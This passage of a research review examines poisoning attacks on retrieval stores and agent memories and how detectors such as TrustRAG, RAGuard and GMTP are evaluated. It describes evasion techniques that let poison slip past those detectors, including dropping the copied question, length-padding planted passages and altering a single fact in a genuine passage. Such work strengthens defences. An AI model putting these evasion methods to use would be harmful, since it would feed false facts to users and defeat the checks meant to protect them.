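This RAGuard, from Cheng and colleagues, is a different system from the one in the ProGRank comparison. It compares the perplexity of a passage's chunks and measures the passage's similarity to the query. A copied question probably affects both signals by raising the similarity and making the start of the passage unlike the rest. RAGuard's false positive rate hardly changed (6.5% with the question and 6.1% without), so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference.

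DRS, which looks for unusual passage vectors, did little better than guessing in either version. The learned scorer is a neural network that Kumar and Sahaym trained on wording, length and embeddings. It did better, but they attribute this to the released passages being short for that corpus, not to their content.

Poison generated from templates can also make a perplexity filter look far better than it would be against a real attacker with an LLM. The filter missed all the released passages, which an LLM had written, but only 6.2% of the poison that Kumar and Sahaym generated from templates for the medical corpus.

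Deleting the copied question from the poison did less damage to defences that compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG's clustering stage, run from its released code on five clean and five planted passages per question, removed 99.6% of the poison with the copied question and 98.0% without it. This stage relies on a third quirk of the test poison, which is that PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for each question. An attack that plants only one memory, such as MemPoison, creates no such cluster for it to detect.

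Those removal rates also don't show that TrustRAG can fail by leaving the LLM with no passages. When it received only the retriever's top five results, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and it removed all five for 84 of the questions.

### A good ranking with a failed threshold

A detector can rank poisoned passages above clean ones, and so keep a high AUROC, but still let almost all of them through.

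Suppose a detector rejects passages that score above 0.50. Clean passages score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and two short planted passages score 0.95 and 0.98. If the attacker pads the planted passages to a normal length, their scores fall to 0.20 and 0.30. The AUROC is still 1 because they still score above every clean passage, but the detector now accepts both.

Kumar and Sahaym produced this failure on the medical corpus by padding the planted passages to match the lengths of clean ones. Ordinary sentences would also have diluted the poison, so in one version they shuffled the padding's words, which kept its length and vocabulary normal but removed its meaning.

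With shuffled padding, the learned scorer's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.953, so an evaluation that gave only the AUROC would have reported a small decline. But the scorer's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. A threshold that allowed a 5% false positive rate would have missed 32.1%. The share of all planted passages that reached the LLM's prompt rose from 0% to 94%.

The scorer had learned that short medical passages are usually poison, so padding a poisoned passage to a normal length made the scorer more likely to admit it. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without the length feature, the miss rate fell from 98.8% to 2.6% and the AUROC rose slightly. A model built from decision trees missed none of the padded passages even with the length feature. The failure therefore comes from one network's thresholding, and other detectors won't necessarily share it.

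The shuffled version also corrected a misleading result about the perplexity filter, which missed 36.1% of the poison padded with ordinary sentences but none of the poison padded with shuffled words. Fluent padding lowers a passage's average perplexity and shuffled padding raises it, so the padding experiment can't isolate the effect of length on the filter. Kumar and Sahaym had presented the filter's failure as their main result in an earlier draft but withdrew that claim.

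A better threshold can help only if the scorer still ranks poisoned passages above clean ones. With both the question and the length difference removed, the learned scorer's AUROC on medical poison was 0.503, no better than guessing. This attack was weak, however, because the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages. A stronger attack on Natural Questions changed only the target fact in a genuine passage and then matched the length. The retriever returned 86.2% of these passages, and the scorer missed 94.8% of those returned. A forged email that changes only a colleague's address would be the same kind of poison.

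Researchers also need more than one such experiment because each corpus has its own cues. Deleting the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 42.1 percentage points on the financial corpus but by only 0.9 points on the medical one. Matching the length raised it by 1.4 points on the financial corpus and 98.3 points on the medical one. With only one of these tests, researchers would have missed the scorer's reliance on a cue in one of the two corpora.

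### How far these results reach

Kumar and Sahaym used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 passages, one small encoder and 40 test questions per condition. A store with millions of passages would offer more competition, so the retriever might return fewer of the passages without a copied question. Kumar and Sahaym generated most of the poison themselves and reimplemented most of the defences, and had to correct an error in their version of DRS. The only attack they designed against a particular detector targeted their own scorer.

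The two measures also work better for judging a corpus than for judging a single result. When Kumar and Sahaym looked at 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence individually, the measures pointed in the wrong direction for 40. Even a clean profile doesn't prove that a test is fair, because other cues may remain.

None of the defences they tested uses an encoder's gradients or sparse features. Their results are a reason to repeat the tests of GMTP and ProGRank with better poison, but they don't show how well either would perform.

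The choice of corpus can affect detection results as much as the wording of the poison. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of hacking documents in two stores, one of security questions and answers and one of Wikipedia articles. Six of nine attacks stayed out of the results for most harmless queries in the security store, but none did in the Wikipedia store, probably because it had few genuine security articles to compete with the planted ones. Thornton estimates that detection difficulty differed between the stores by a factor of 13 to 62. Nine attacks per store are too few to support a precise figure, but a detector tested only on Wikipedia could look much better than it would in a company's security documentation.

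In the same study, how well one defence worked depended on the attack. Combining keyword and vector search cut the success rate of 50 gradient-guided attacks from 38% to zero. When Thornton optimised new attacks for both kinds of search, 20% to 44% succeeded, depending on how much weight the system gave to each.

### Errors that a defence adds

The usual attack success rate has a blind spot of its own. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recorded four answers to every question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Comparing the two poisoned answers shows both the attacks that the defence stopped and the wrong answers that appeared only after someone switched it on. If P is the share of questions in the first group and J the share in the second, the net benefit is

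N = P − J

When an adapted version of TrustRAG was tested on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. Counting only prevented attacks would have shown 20 successes for the defence.

Those counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, but a response can mention a claim in order to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented errors but only 6 of the 20 added ones, so the defence had helped. An LLM judge classified 35 responses as endorsing the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 with it. By the same judge's count, a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

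These results come from adapted defences tested on small samples, and the judge often gave uncertain verdicts on whether TrustRAG's answers to clean questions were correct. The results therefore do not show whether TrustRAG preserves accuracy on clean questions in this setting.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use the encoder's similarity scores. One checks for an unusual gap between the scores of the retrieved passages, and the system declines to answer if there is one. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, this detector stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that planted one passage per question. With five planted passages per question, it stopped none of 96, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46.

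One planted passage that scores 0.95 stands out among clean passages that score 0.60, but five that all score about 0.95 fill the top five places and leave no gap. TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern because its clustering needs several similar passages. As measured by the simple text search, it made no net difference with one planted passage but cut the attacker's answers from 96 to 32 with five. If a researcher tests only one number of planted passages, that choice may determine which method does better.

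### When poison is rare

Most tests contain far more poison than a real store would. Planted passages made up 1.5% to 2.3% of Kumar and Sahaym's corpora, compared with 0.01% in the earlier example of ten planted passages in a store of 100,000.

The share of alarms that are real depends on that base rate. If π is the share of passages that are poisoned, then

precision = TPR · π / ( TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π) )

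In that store, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would catch nine or ten planted passages and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be about 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned passages, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean passage in 10,000. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean passages without a false alarm. Many published thresholds are based on far fewer. Kumar and Sahaym fitted their thresholds for perplexity and RAGuard on at most 200 clean passages, so the 99th percentile was the second-highest score.

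Checking only the retrieved passages reduces the number of checks, but an agent searches its memory often. If it retrieves ten entries at each of a task's 20 steps, a 1% false positive rate produces about two false alarms.

### What a sound test should report

Kumar and Sahaym propose rules for reporting that apply equally well to detectors that read the encoder. With a few additions for rare poison and for comparison with text filters, a sound test would report:

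1. The containment and length overlap of the poison in the form the attack inserts it, and the number of planted passages per question.
2. At least two controls that each remove one cue, with the share of altered passages that the retriever still returns.
3. The detection and false positive rates at the threshold an operator would use, set on separate clean passages, alongside the AUROC.
4. Results on fluent poison that has no optimised tokens and no obvious commands.
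5. The results of a text-only detector on the same passages, at the same false positive rate.
6. An attack designed against the detector, and how well that attack works when the detector is off.

The table checks the three main encoder-based methods against this list. All three papers appeared before the two measures did.

| Reported | GMTP | ProGRank | MEMSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and length overlap | No | No | No |
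| Controls that remove a cue | One: fewer optimised tokens | No | One: synonyms |
| False positive rate at the threshold | Yes, 2.3% to 5.1% | No, it reranks passages | Yes, 0% on synthetic entries |
| Fluent poison | No | No | No |
| Text-only detector at the same false positive rate | No, perplexity at a fixed threshold | No, GRADA without false positive rates | Roughly: GPT-4o-mini, which did better |
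| Attack designed against the detector | No | Yes, but only with the defence on | Yes, and retrieval did not suffer |

Containment is especially important for Gowda's MEMSAD, because a planted memory that copies a past question will automatically score high. It also matters for ProGRank, because the white-box search in PoisonedRAG's released code starts from the text of the question, and parts of that text may survive in the finished passage. Yin and colleagues could measure how much survives in the passages they already have.

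GMTP would be the easiest of the three to retest. Kim and colleagues have published their code, and Kumar and Sahaym say it is the only suitable detector they could have run on an ordinary processor but didn't. Testing GMTP on PoisonedRAG's released passages, with and without the copied question, would supply the missing results on fluent poison.
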